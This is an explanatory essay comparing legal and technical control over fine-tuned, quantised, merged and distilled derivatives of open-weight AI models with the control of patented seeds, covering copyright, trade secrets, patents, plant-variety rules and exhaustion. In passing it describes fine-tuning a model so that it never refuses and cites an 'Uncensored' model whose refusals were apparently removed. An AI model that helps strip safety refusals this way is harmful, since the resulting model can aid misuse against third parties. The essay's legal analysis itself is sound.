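# Controlling Fine-Tuned and Distilled Derivatives of Released AI Models, Compared with Patented Seeds

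## How released models and patented seeds reproduce

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The developer that publishes the weights (the releaser) has no technical control over other people's copies. Other people shrink the model, retrain it, blend it with other models or train new models on its answers. Each result is a derivative, which others can build on in turn. Control over derivatives covers every legal or technical way a releaser or a government influences who may make them, whether they identify the original model, how people use them, and whether anyone can withdraw a dangerous one.

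Seed companies faced a similar problem earlier. In the 1990s they began selling crops with patented traits (inherited properties, such as resistance to a weedkiller), and every harvest of these crops also produces new seed with the same trait. The companies responded with patents, contracts with growers, lawsuits and proposals for sterile seed. How far these measures apply to models depends on how models and seeds reproduce, which they do quite differently.

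### Weights and the four kinds of derivative

*Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, defines weights as "the numerical settings a model learns during training". When someone uses a language model, software turns the text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the probabilities fit the training text. The result is a file of numbers, which takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each. The file contains no list of facts or rules that an owner could read and delete.

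Suppose a laboratory releases a model of that size, called Alder, under a licence that requires credit and forbids some uses. Alder answers questions in several languages and refuses to help write malware. Four strangers named Quinn, Fay, Mara and Dev then obtain it.

Quinn wants to run Alder on a laptop, so he makes a **quantised copy**, which stores the same weights at lower precision. A common method is to choose a scale *s* for each small block of weights and replace each weight *w* with the whole number nearest to *w/s*. With *s* = 0.1, the weights 0.12, −0.32 and 0.70 become 1, −3 and 7, which the software later multiplies by *s* to get 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7. At 4 bits per weight, the file shrinks to a little over 4 gigabytes. Quinn's copy loses a little of Alder's knowledge but otherwise behaves much the same, including in what it refuses to do.

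Fay wants a model that plays characters in a game and never refuses. She makes a **fine-tune** by training Alder further on a few thousand of her own dialogues. In full fine-tuning, training can change every weight, though most end up close to where they started. Training an adapter, a small add-on file, takes fewer computing resources. In the most popular type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), Fay freezes each large table of weights *W* and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product the software adds to it: *W′ = W + BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many. With either method, Fay's model keeps nearly all of Alder's knowledge and skill, losing only what her training overwrote. An adapter is odd to police because Fay can publish it without any of Alder's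 numbers, but it does nothing until someone loads it on top of Alder.

Mara makes a **merge** by averaging each weight in Alder with the matching weight in a mathematics model that somebody else fine-tuned from Alder: *w = λw₁ + (1 − λ)w₂*, where *λ* sets the share of each model. This requires no training, but the two files must have the same layout. The method works best when the models share an ancestor, because otherwise weights in matching positions serve unrelated functions. The merge has some mixture of both models' abilities, and Mara tests it to find out which.

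Dev makes a **distilled model** by putting many questions to Alder (the teacher) and training a smaller model (the student) on the answers. Laboratories do this with their own models. Google distilled Gemma from Gemini and Anthropic distilled Haiku from Opus, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview from the software analyst firm RedMonk. Because Alder's weights are public, Dev can also record the probability that Alder gives to each possible token, which teaches the student more than the text alone would. The student learns whatever the questions drew out. If Dev asked only about chemistry homework, the student learns little of Alder's French, and it learns Alder's refusals only if some of the questions provoked them. The student need not contain any of Alder's weights. Many distillers start from another released model instead of from random weights, so their students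 inherit weights from one model and behaviour from another.

| Derivative | Alder's numbers in the file | Rough cost to make |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn's quantised copy | All of them, rounded | Under $10 |
| Fay's full fine-tune | All of them, slightly shifted | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars |
| Fay's adapter | None, but useless without Alder | $10 to $100 |
| Mara's merge | Averaged with another model's | Under $10 |
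| Dev's distilled model | None necessarily | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars |

These costs are order-of-magnitude estimates for a model of Alder's size, on graphics processors rented at two or three dollars an hour. The cost of distillation varies most, because the maker pays for both the answers and the training. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. At those prices, 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $440 from GLM-5.2 or $5,000 from Claude Fable 5. Costs also depend on model size, and the largest open-weight models are hundreds of times bigger than Alder. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to RedMonk, so even at 4 bits per parameter it would fill 1.4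 terabytes. Few people can run a model that large at home, let alone retrain it, though anyone can store it.

Makers also combine these methods. Hugging Face, the largest host (a platform that stores and distributes models), lists a file called Qwen-Image-2.1-Uncensored-Quantized on its *Models* page, with 2.18 million downloads. Judging by the name, somebody removed the refusals from an image model by Alibaba and then shrank it.

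### How a trait passes from seed to harvest

Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean is the standard example of a seed with a patented trait. The herbicide glyphosate kills a plant by blocking an enzyme that the plant needs to grow. Monsanto added a gene for a version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block. The plant copies this gene with the rest of its DNA into every new cell, including the cells of its beans. Soybeans mostly fertilise themselves, so little outside pollen dilutes the trait. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Bowman v. Monsanto*, a 2013 decision on replanted soybeans, that one seed can grow a plant with "dozens of genetically identical beans". Monsanto's licence let growers plant the seed for one season and eat or sell the harvest, but not replant it.

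The company cared because replanted seeds multiply quickly. Assume that each plant yields 40 beans (the court said only "dozens"), the farmer replants every bean and every plant survives. One seed gives 40 beans after the first generation, 1,600 after the second, 64,000 after the third and 40⁴ = 2,560,000 after the fourth. With one soybean season a year, that takes four years. Even the fourth planting, of 64,000 seeds, would fit on perhaps half an acre.

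Unlike seeds, model files can be copied without growing new generations. Alder's 16 gigabytes download in about two minutes over a one-gigabit connection. The copy is exact, the original is still there, and any number of people can download it at once for almost nothing. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, and Hugging Face's catalogue shows 7.52 million downloads for it, nearly three times the soybean farmer's fourth harvest. But download counts are a crude measure. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that automated systems inflate the count by fetching the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves thousands of customers from its own machines counts as one download.

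### The size of the family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces how models descend from one another, using the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can tag a model with its parent and the type of link (fine-tune, quantised copy, adapter or merge), and the study uses these tags to draw family trees. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has eighteen direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. Across the dataset, people build on fine-tunes far more often than on quantised copies or adapters. Most trees are wide and shallow. The data contain 191,072 parent-to-child links between fine-tunes, but only 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 of four. A few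 lines reach a depth of nearly 40.

These counts are minimums because they include only the links that uploaders chose to record. None of the four tags covers distillation, so Dev's model would appear without a parent model. A derivative that a company keeps on its own servers would not appear at all.

The collection has since grown to 3,192,960 models. According to AI World, which charts Hugging Face's data, the first million took more than 1,000 days and the second million 335. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, summarising Hugging Face's summer 2026 figures, reports that 85.6 per cent of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5 per cent account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. A releaser that wants its name on popular derivatives therefore has few to watch. This concentration helps much less against dangerous derivatives, because a single user may be enough to cause harm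 with one.

Even the size of the largest family is uncertain. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, or over 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is included. Its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. By the end of November 凤凰网 had it above 170,000, about what that rate would predict. Alibaba itself claimed more than 300,000 in August, as quoted in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The total evidently varies by a factor of two depending on how a derivative is defined. Reproduction is concentrated on any of these counts. Lambert and Brand found that 69 per cent of the new fine-tunes and adaptations they tracked in February 2026 were based on a Qwen model, so Alibaba's choice of licence terms affects most of the new derivatives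 in their sample.

Downloads are also concentrated among intermediaries that repackage released models for users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads. In its sample of the most popular models, quantised models drew 12.2 per cent of downloads in 2025, adapter-style fine-tunes 8.8 per cent and merges 1.3 per cent. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) supplied over 22 per cent of recent downloads. A repackaged copy can draw more downloads than its source. Hugging Face lists 1.38 million downloads for one quantised copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 117,000 for the DeepSeek original.

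### Where the comparison is weak

Monsanto and its partners sold Roundup Ready seed to growers who had accepted a licence, so the company knew who its customers were and where they farmed. Releasers of AI models usually don't know who uses their models or where. Some require users to accept conditions or share their details before downloading, but Longpre and colleagues found that such models made up only a few per cent of downloads. Once a single user reposts the file elsewhere, others can download it without meeting those requirements.

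A soybean field also stays in one place for months, where a neighbour can see it and an investigator can take a leaf to test. Training Fay's adapter takes an afternoon on a rented processor in a data centre, possibly in another country.

A replanted Roundup Ready bean either has the resistance gene or lacks it, and a laboratory test can show which. Models change less predictably from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that 23 per cent of parent-child pairs differed in their listed task (text generation, say, or classification), that derivatives listed fewer languages than their parents, and that even the licence label often changed. Two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that fine-tuners tend to change models in the same ways. These findings come from uploaders' public descriptions of the models, not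 from weights or behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence of how the models themselves change. Even so, a descendant forty generations down is unlikely to carry anything as definite as a resistance gene. The analogy mostly fails for a distilled model. The closest equivalent in farming would be a breeder who observed resistant plants without taking any and then developed the same resistance in an unrelated line.

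Growing a soybean crop produces new seed whether or not the farmer wants it, but running a model does not produce a derivative. Someone has to decide to make one. This difference favours the releaser, because a contract or statute can forbid that distinct act.

### Four aims of control

People who want control over derivatives want it for different reasons.

**Revenue** was Monsanto's reason for restricting its seed. The Supreme Court explained the one-season licence as a way to make farmers buy from the company each year. Model licences can also include terms that protect revenue. Cooley lists limits on commercial use and volume, and bans on using a model or its outputs to train a competitor. In the Alder case, the main threat to revenue is Dev, whose student model may compete with the teacher model.

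**Credit** takes a derivative's maker almost no effort to give, and some licences require it through attribution or branding terms. The difficult case here is Quinn, a stranger to Alder. If he removes the laboratory's name from a popular quantised copy, Alder loses recognition for work that is nearly all its own.

**Preventing misuse** concerns Fay's model or a user of it whom Fay has never met. RedMonk reports that Anthropic says its main worry about open-weight models is their lack of guardrails, not competition. Guardrails can also hinder defenders. When attackers struck Hugging Face, closed models refused to help the company respond, so it turned to the open-weight GLM.

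**National security** concerns which countries obtain a model and which come to depend on one. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House floated sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Such a ban would restrict a model's users even though its foreign releaser may want no restrictions.

A tool that serves one of these aims can be useless for another. Companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect will pay under a royalty clause, but a fraudster will ignore it. Proving that Fay's model descends from Alder would get the laboratory credit without making the model less harmful. Seed companies built their system mainly to protect their revenue from farmers, who had to buy new seed each spring or save it in plain view. That system's record is therefore decent evidence about how releasers might get paid, but much weaker evidence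 about whether anyone can stop misuse.

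## Finding a legal right that reaches derivatives

If Alder's laboratory wants to make Quinn credit it, or to stop Fay from publishing her fine-tune, it needs a legal right that applies to files other people have made. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and most people who obtain a derivative never agreed to one. Seed companies had patents on genes and, in many countries, a separate right in whole plant varieties, both of which also bind people who have agreed to no contract. Releasers have no right designed for models, so they have to try copyright, trade secrecy, the EU's database right, unfair competition law and patents.

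### How a gene patent follows the harvest

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from filing. For plants, courts and lawmakers have to decide whether the patent covers later generations that the owner never produced or sold.

Article 8 of the EU's *Directive 98/44/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 1998) extends a patent on a plant with a special characteristic to everything that people grow from it by "propagation or multiplication", provided the offspring have the same characteristic. The offspring may take "an identical or divergent form", so the patent still applies if a breeder crosses the trait into another variety, and the article sets no limit on generations. A patent on a process for producing such plants covers the first plants produced and, on the same terms, their descendants. Under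 Article 9, a patent on genetic information extends to any material that contains the information, as long as the information "performs its function" there.

*Monsanto v. Cefetra* tested that last condition. Monsanto had no patent on Roundup Ready soybeans in Argentina, where farmers grew them on a large scale. In 2005 and 2006 traders shipped three cargoes of Argentine soy meal to Amsterdam. Customs officers detained the cargoes, and Monsanto found the gene and the resistant enzyme in samples it took. It then asked a Dutch court to stop the importers.

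The EU Court of Justice ruled against Monsanto (*Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) dated 6 July 2010*, European Patent Office, 2010). The court took the present tense of "performs" literally, so the gene must be performing its function in the material at issue. That function is to protect a plant from weedkiller, actual or foreseeable, so a living plant counts even if nobody sprays it. Soy meal doesn't count, because it is dead and nobody would spray it. Monsanto argued that the gene had worked earlier, in the growing plants, and could work again if somebody moved it into a living cell. The court answered that one or the other would always be true, so the condition would exclude nothing. It also refused to protect the DNA sequence as such, because an applicant can patent a sequence only by stating what it does. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Monsanto v. Cefetra, European Court of Justice,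 6 July 2010*, the ruling also bars member states from giving such patents wider protection under national law.

Suppose a legislature wrote the same two articles for models. They would cover Quinn's copy, since he made it by copying Alder and it has Alder's abilities. They would also cover Fay's model, because she removed the refusals but kept nearly everything else. Mara's merge could raise the *Cefetra* problem. If she had given Alder a share of only 5 per cent, Alder's numbers would be in the file but might have no measurable effect. The articles would also be harder to draft for models than for seeds, because a model has no single part, like a gene, that the law could name.

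### The essentially derived variety

Plant breeders also have a right that covers a whole variety, such as a named rose or wheat. It comes from the UPOV Convention, a treaty on plant varieties, and lets the breeder control who multiplies and markets the variety. Under a large exception called the **breeder's exemption**, anyone may use a protected variety to breed new ones. UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Exceptions to the Breeder's Right* (2009) give the example of someone who crosses protected variety A with unprotected variety B to get variety C. That person needs no permission to breed C or, normally, to sell it.

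In the treaty's 1978 version, UPOV explains, the breeder of A had a say only if producing C commercially required using A again and again. A rival could therefore pick out a mutant of a protected rose with a slightly different colour and sell it as a new variety. The 1991 version dealt with this by creating the **essentially derived variety**. Anyone may still breed one, but multiplying or marketing it requires the consent of the breeder of the original ("initial") variety. UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2023) take the definition apart. The new variety must meet three conditions:

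1. It is predominantly derived from the initial variety, directly or through other varieties, and keeps its essential characteristics. "Predominantly" means that it keeps almost the whole genome. A variety with a single parent, made by mutation or gene editing for example, meets this test automatically. One with several parents can meet it if the breeder repeatedly crossed the offspring back to the initial variety. Essential characteristics are the ones fundamental to the variety as a whole, such as those behind its performance or value.
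2. It is clearly distinguishable from the initial variety. (If it isn't, a separate clause puts it under the original breeder's right anyway.)
3. It otherwise matches the initial variety's essential characteristics, except for differences that the act of derivation caused. The notes set no maximum number of differences, and essential characteristics may be among them.

Fay's fine-tune fits this definition well. It has one parent, its weights and knowledge are still close to Alder's, and her training caused the differences that make it easy to tell apart. The third condition allows for such changes, so it wouldn't help her to argue that refusing is one of Alder's essential characteristics. Under a rule like this, she could train the model freely but would need the laboratory's consent to distribute it. Mara's merge would probably qualify too, because one parent is Alder and the other descends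 from Alder, much like a backcross. If Dev had started from random weights, his student would have none of Alder's "genome", and he could sell it.

The treaty also gives rights over derived varieties only to the breeder of the initial variety, even in a long line of descent. If C comes from B and B comes from A, A's breeder can block sales of C but B's breeder can't. Under the same rule, a model forty generations down would need one upstream consent instead of forty, if it still met the definition. But if Alder turned out to be a fine-tune of a Qwen model, Alder's laboratory would have no rights over Fay's model.

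Derivation is harder to prove. Two breeders who work from the same stock towards the same goal can end up with very similar varieties, so similarity alone isn't enough. According to UPOV, the original breeder's evidence may in some situations oblige the other to produce a breeding history, which for a model would mean training records. There are also few national court rulings on the concept, and AIPH's *Explanatory Notes (EXN) on Essentially Derived Varieties (EDV)*, a commentary from the ornamental plant trade, describes them as so inconsistent that suing was too risky. A legislature that borrowed the definition for models would get a sensible structure but little experience of how to apply it.

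### Copyright in weights

Copyright is the obvious candidate because it covers both copies and adaptations and arises without registration. Most model licences also assume it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 85 per cent had an explicit licence and 61.4 per cent used permissive open-source licences, which are essentially copyright licences. Such a licence covers little if nobody owns copyright in the weights.

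Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that model weights probably can't be copyrighted in the United States, because a copyrightable work needs a human author. The US Copyright Office applies this rule to AI-generated pictures and text by asking whether a person had "creative control" and "actually formed" the expression. It compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, which don't make the customer an author. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is similar, since the developer picks the data and methods, but an automated process sets billions of weights that no person chose.

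Another objection to copyright in weights is that they are functional. US copyright law excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", however someone writes it down, and weights are in effect the procedure that turns a model's input into its output. This objection would remain even if a court found that the weights had a human author.

An obvious reply is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program, which few people can read either. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, and weights have no such original. They consider three other routes:

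- **The training data.** A creative selection of material can have its own copyright, but scraping whatever is on the web isn't creative, and a model isn't "substantially similar" to its dataset in the way that a derivative work has to be.
- **Memorised text.** A laboratory could make its model memorise text that the laboratory owns, and then claim that every copy of the model contains the text. Authors who sue AI companies make much the same argument, so the companies have good reason to avoid it.
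- **The software that runs the model.** This probably is copyrightable, but users can run the weights with other software.

The best counter-argument is that a model reflects its developers' deliberate choices, and it is stronger for some models than for others. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting, although the camera formed the image. A laboratory makes comparable choices during post-training, the later stage that teaches a model how to behave. Its staff write example dialogues, describe the character they want, rank competing answers and retrain until they like the result, which gives them much closer control than typing a prompt would. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, leave open whether choosing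 data, algorithms and parameters amounts to authorship. They also think that a dataset for fine-tuning in a specific domain is more likely to qualify for protection than a general scrape of the web.

This argument would give Alder's laboratory only limited help, because many of the laboratory's choices aim at accuracy and the objection about function still applies to them. Its best claim to authorship concerns Alder's manner and refusals, which Fay trained away. The knowledge she kept came mostly from text that other people wrote. Henderson and Lemley seem to have the better case for weights as a whole, though a court might find enough authorship in a heavily post-trained model.

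Nobody has had to decide whether copyright protects model weights. Chae and colleagues report no settled precedent, and Beldiman (2026), in *From Software to Models*, finds "serious doubts" about such protection. Meta sent takedown requests over unofficial copies of its Llama model in 2023, but Henderson and Lemley write that the company gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests.

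The official statements address related questions. Penn Libraries explains that in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US appeals court refused copyright for a picture because it had no human author. The law firm Finnegan reported in March 2026 that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the author, so the court didn't have to decide how much human control is enough. The Copyright Office restated the human-authorship rule in January 2025, according to Neal & Leroy's *Taking a Closer Look*. The Office did discuss weights in a pre-publication report on training in May 2025, but the issue was whether copying them infringes the rights of authors whose works the model has memorised.

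Those authors may have a stronger claim to the weights than the developer. Franceschelli and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the start of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The model assigned each of the last three words a probability above 0.9, which makes sense only if it had memorised them. It can't have memorised all its training data, because the 15 trillion tokens would fill about 32 terabytes but its weights fill only 140 gigabytes.

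Courts disagree about whether a model can itself be an infringing copy. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that a Munich court treated memorised works in a model's parameters as copies, while the UK High Court held in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that a model is not an "infringing copy". Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) describes a July 2026 judgment that again found infringement in the model itself, where it is stored on German servers. That judgment is not final. If the German view holds, a songwriter whose lyrics remain in Quinn's copy could take action against it in Germany, even if Alder's laboratory could not.

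### What publication does to a trade secret

Trade secret protection doesn't require an author. In the US and the EU, it covers information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unreleased weights easily qualify, but they lose protection once they are published. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court said that when an owner discloses a secret to people with no duty to keep it, "his property right is extinguished".

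Making people accept a licence before they download doesn't change this unless the licence also requires them to keep the file confidential, which would defeat the purpose of an open release. After a leak, the company can still pursue whoever leaked the weights, but it has much less chance against strangers who find them once they are widely available online.

The laboratory can keep secret whatever it didn't publish, such as its training data, its training code and earlier versions of the model. This protects it against a thief, but Quinn, Fay and Mara used none of those things.

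Maize breeders use secrecy more effectively by selling hybrid seed and keeping the inbred parent lines to themselves. In 1994 a US appeals court upheld an award of about $47 million to Pioneer Hi-Bred against a competitor, Holden, that had developed its own lines from Pioneer's secret parent material. So trade secrecy can reach a derivative, but only while the parent is secret. An AI company can get similar protection by selling access to a model and keeping the weights secret, but not if it releases the weights.

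### The EU database right

The EU gives database makers their own right, which requires investment instead of creativity. The 1996 Database Directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that are arranged systematically and can be accessed individually. A maker that invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents can, for fifteen years, stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. The United States has no equivalent.

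Franceschelli and colleagues think weights could arguably qualify. A weights file is a collection of numbers, software can retrieve each one separately, and producing them is expensive. The same reasoning would give someone who fine-tunes a model a right in the new weights.

There are two strong objections, both from 2004 rulings of the EU Court of Justice. In the *Fixtures Marketing* cases, the court treated items as independent only if they can be separated without losing the value of their contents. A football fixture qualifies because its date and teams mean something without the rest of the list, but a single weight from Alder's third layer, such as 0.12, means nothing on its own. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill*, the court counted investment in finding and collecting existing material but excluded investment in creating material. Training creates the weights, so investment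 in training would probably be excluded. A laboratory could reply that training extracts patterns already in the data, but that stretches the idea of collecting.

The database right seems unlikely to help most releasers. Even a laboratory that overcame these objections would have to be based in the EU to claim the right under the directive. Mistral, a French company, could qualify, but Alibaba and Moonshot could not unless an EU company in their group had made the investment.

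### Unfair competition in China

The clearest ruling in favour of a model's developer comes from China. In June 2020 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, launched an effect that turns a user's face into a comic character in real time. Douyin had trained the model behind it on artists' hand-drawn characters. Seven weeks later a company called Yiruike launched a very similar effect, and Douyin sued.

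The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on appeal on 31 March 2025. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court found the two models nearly identical in structure and in the data of their convolutional layers (the layers that process the image), and it protected Douyin's model under unfair competition law but not under copyright. China's Supreme People's Court later included the case in a set of model cases meant to keep lower courts consistent. According to its summary, translated in China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the court inferred copying because Yiruike probably had access to Douyin's model, the parameters matched, and Yiruike had no adequate evidence of developing its own model. The court held that Douyin's investment in the structure and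 parameters had given it a "competitive interest", which Yiruike harmed by using them directly to win the same users.

The court protected the model's weights without asking who authored them, which no US court has done. But the facts were favourable, because Yiruike was a direct competitor and had no permission to copy the model. An open-weight licence gives everyone permission to copy, so a releaser would have to show that the defendant breached it. Quinn and Fay may not compete with Alder's laboratory. The ruling is most useful against a company that takes a released model, breaks the licence and sells a rival product.

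### Patents on models

A patent on a model's design could work much like a gene patent, because running any derivative with the same design would use the invention. The obstacle is getting a suitable patent. US courts don't accept a bare set of data as an invention, so a laboratory can't claim Alder's weights by themselves. It could try to claim an architecture, a training method, or a way of compressing or running a model.

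In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, invalidated Recentive's patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television programmes each station shows. The court reasoned that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is an unpatentable abstract idea unless the patent discloses an improvement to the machine learning itself. Retraining a model on new data didn't count as an improvement, because all machine learning works that way. On that reasoning, a patent on fine-tuning a language model to play game characters would fail.

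*Ex parte Desjardins* concerned a Google DeepMind patent application for a way to train a model on a second task without losing its ability to do the first. The method estimates how much each weight matters to the first task, then keeps the important weights close to their old values while the model learns the second. A US Patent Office panel that included the agency's director accepted this as an improvement in how the model works. It therefore withdrew the finding that the method was too abstract to patent, though a separate rejection for obviousness stood. The office later made the decision binding on its examiners and judges, but the decision doesn't bind the courts.

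The invention claimed in *Desjardins* is a way of fine-tuning, and a patent on it would apply whichever model someone started from. It would cover Fay only if she trained in that particular way, and it would equally cover someone who trained a Qwen model that way. The patent might not cover the finished model either. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the Federal Circuit held that the US rule against importing the products of a patented process applies to physical goods, not information. If Fay trained her model abroad, that rule would not stop her from sending the file to the United States. Article 8 of the EU directive gives the owner of a plant-breeding process much broader protection, since it also covers the descendants of the plants produced.

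Architecture patents would reach further. Google has held a US patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, since 2019, but its claims describe an encoder paired with a decoder, and most current language models have only a decoder. No laboratory is known to have asserted a patent against a derivative of its own model. Many have given up the chance to do so by releasing models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes a patent licence for users. Chae and colleagues found Apache 2.0 on 223 of their 500 models.

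### The rights applied to Alder

The table assumes that Alder's laboratory meets each right's formal requirements and that its licence doesn't already allow what Quinn, Fay or Mara did. The entries for copyright and the database right also assume that a court would accept that the right exists in weights, which is doubtful for both.

| Right | Quinn's quantised copy | Fay's fine-tune | Mara's merge |
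|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Covered as a copy, despite the rounding | Full fine-tune probably covered as an adaptation; a separate adapter file much less likely | Probably covered; the maker of the mathematics model might also have a claim |
| Trade secret | Not covered, because Alder is public | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU database right | Covered, since he took all the contents | Making it involved copying all the contents; unclear whether the changed numbers still count | Same doubt as for the fine-tune |
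| Chinese unfair competition law | Only if he competes with the laboratory | Only if she competes with the laboratory | Only if she competes with the laboratory |
| Patent on Alder's architecture | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Patent on a training method | Not covered, because he did no training | Covered only if she used that method | Not covered, because she did no training |
| Essentially derived variety rule, if a legislature extended it to models | Covered, as too similar to count as distinct | Covered | Probably covered, because both parents come from Alder |

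## What a sale or a free download gives away

Suppose Alder's laboratory does hold a patent or copyright that covers Alder. It gives up part of that right when it publishes the weights, and the rule of **exhaustion** determines how much. Once a patent owner sells an article, or authorises someone else to sell it, the patent no longer controls what later owners do with that article. The buyer of a patented tractor can drive, lend or sell it without permission, but can't build a second tractor to the same design.

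Driving a tractor is clearly different from building one. Planting a soybean is harder to classify as use or manufacture, because it uses up one bean and produces dozens. Running a model raises the same difficulty, because the computer must first copy the file into memory.

### The grain-elevator beans

Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, grew two soybean crops a year. For the first, he bought Roundup Ready seed under Monsanto's one-season licence, planted all of it and sold the harvest to a grain elevator, a business that stores grain and resells it for food and animal feed. He thought the second, late-season crop was too risky to justify Monsanto's price, so he bought ordinary soybeans from the elevator and planted those. Elevators generally can't sell grain as seed, but the soybeans they sell may still grow if planted.

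These beans came from his neighbours' harvests. Most of the neighbours grew Roundup Ready, so Bowman expected many of the beans to carry the trait. He sprayed the field with glyphosate, and a good share of the plants survived. He saved their beans for the next year's late crop, sometimes adding more from the elevator, and harvested eight crops this way. Monsanto sued, and a district court awarded it $84,456.

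Bowman's defence was exhaustion. Monsanto's licence let his neighbours sell their harvests to the elevator, so the beans he bought had already gone through an authorised sale. In its opinion, which WIPO reproduces, the Supreme Court agreed that he could eat those beans, feed them to his animals or resell them. But he had grown new beans, which Monsanto had never sold or earned anything from. The court ruled against him unanimously in 2013, reasoning that a patent owner gets one reward for each article sold. If buyers could make endless copies, the patent would protect only the first sale instead of lasting twenty years.

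Bowman argued that planting is the normal way to use a seed. The court accepted that reproducing an article is a kind of use, but exhaustion had never covered it. In an 1882 case, for instance, the buyer of a patented tie for cotton bales could not use its buckle to make a new tie. The court also pointed to the Plant Variety Protection Act, which gives breeders a weaker right than a patent and lets farmers save seed. Congress wrote no such exception into the Patent Act. If a sale ended control over later generations, a patent would protect breeders less than the weaker right does.

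Farmers who buy seed for planting can still plant it under Monsanto's licence, and the court thought that a farmer who bought such seed without a written licence could reasonably claim an implied one to grow a single crop.

Bowman also argued that the beans had made the copies, since soybeans sprout by themselves unless stored carefully. The court called this the "blame-the-bean defense" and rejected it, because Bowman had bought beans he expected to carry the trait, killed the plants without it, saved the survivors' seed and decided when to plant again.

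The justices limited their ruling to these facts and left two situations open. In one, the article reproduces outside the buyer's control, as when wind carries seed into a neighbour's field. In the other, copying is "a necessary but incidental step in using the item for another purpose", and here the court cited a section of copyright law on computer programs. Lim (2013), in *Self-Replicating Technologies and the Challenge for the Patent and Antitrust Laws*, quotes the US government's point from the briefs that people often can't use a program without making another copy. Paul, Kacedon and Mourad (2013), in *Patent Exhaustion Doctrine Does Not Permit a Farmer to Reproduce Patented Seeds*, thought the ruling left the most uncertainty in biotechnology and software.

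Models are reproduced outside the owner's control only in marginal cases, such as when a backup service copies Quinn's laptop overnight, but incidental copying happens every time anyone runs Alder.

### What the owner keeps after a sale or a gift

Four years after *Bowman*, the Supreme Court decided a case about a company that wanted to control the very articles it had sold. Lexmark offered printer cartridges at two prices. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark Int'l, Inc* (2017), customers could pay full price and refill the cartridge, or take a discount and sign a contract to use it once and return it only to Lexmark. Other firms bought the empty cartridges from customers anyway, refilled them and resold them. One of them, Impression Products, had not signed the contract, so Lexmark sued it for patent infringement.

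The Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark in *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017), holding that a sale ends all the seller's patent rights in the item, whatever terms the customer accepted and wherever the sale took place. Rantanen, on the blog Patently-O, gives the votes as 8–0 for sales inside the United States and 7–1 for sales abroad, and quotes the court's concern that goods would otherwise carry a "legal cloud on title".

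Lexmark could still sue its own customers for breach of contract, but not people who had no contract with it. Monsanto had made the same complaint in *Bowman*. Lim reports that the company said it would need a contract with everyone who might obtain its soybeans, including anyone who got beans "snatched off the back of a truck".

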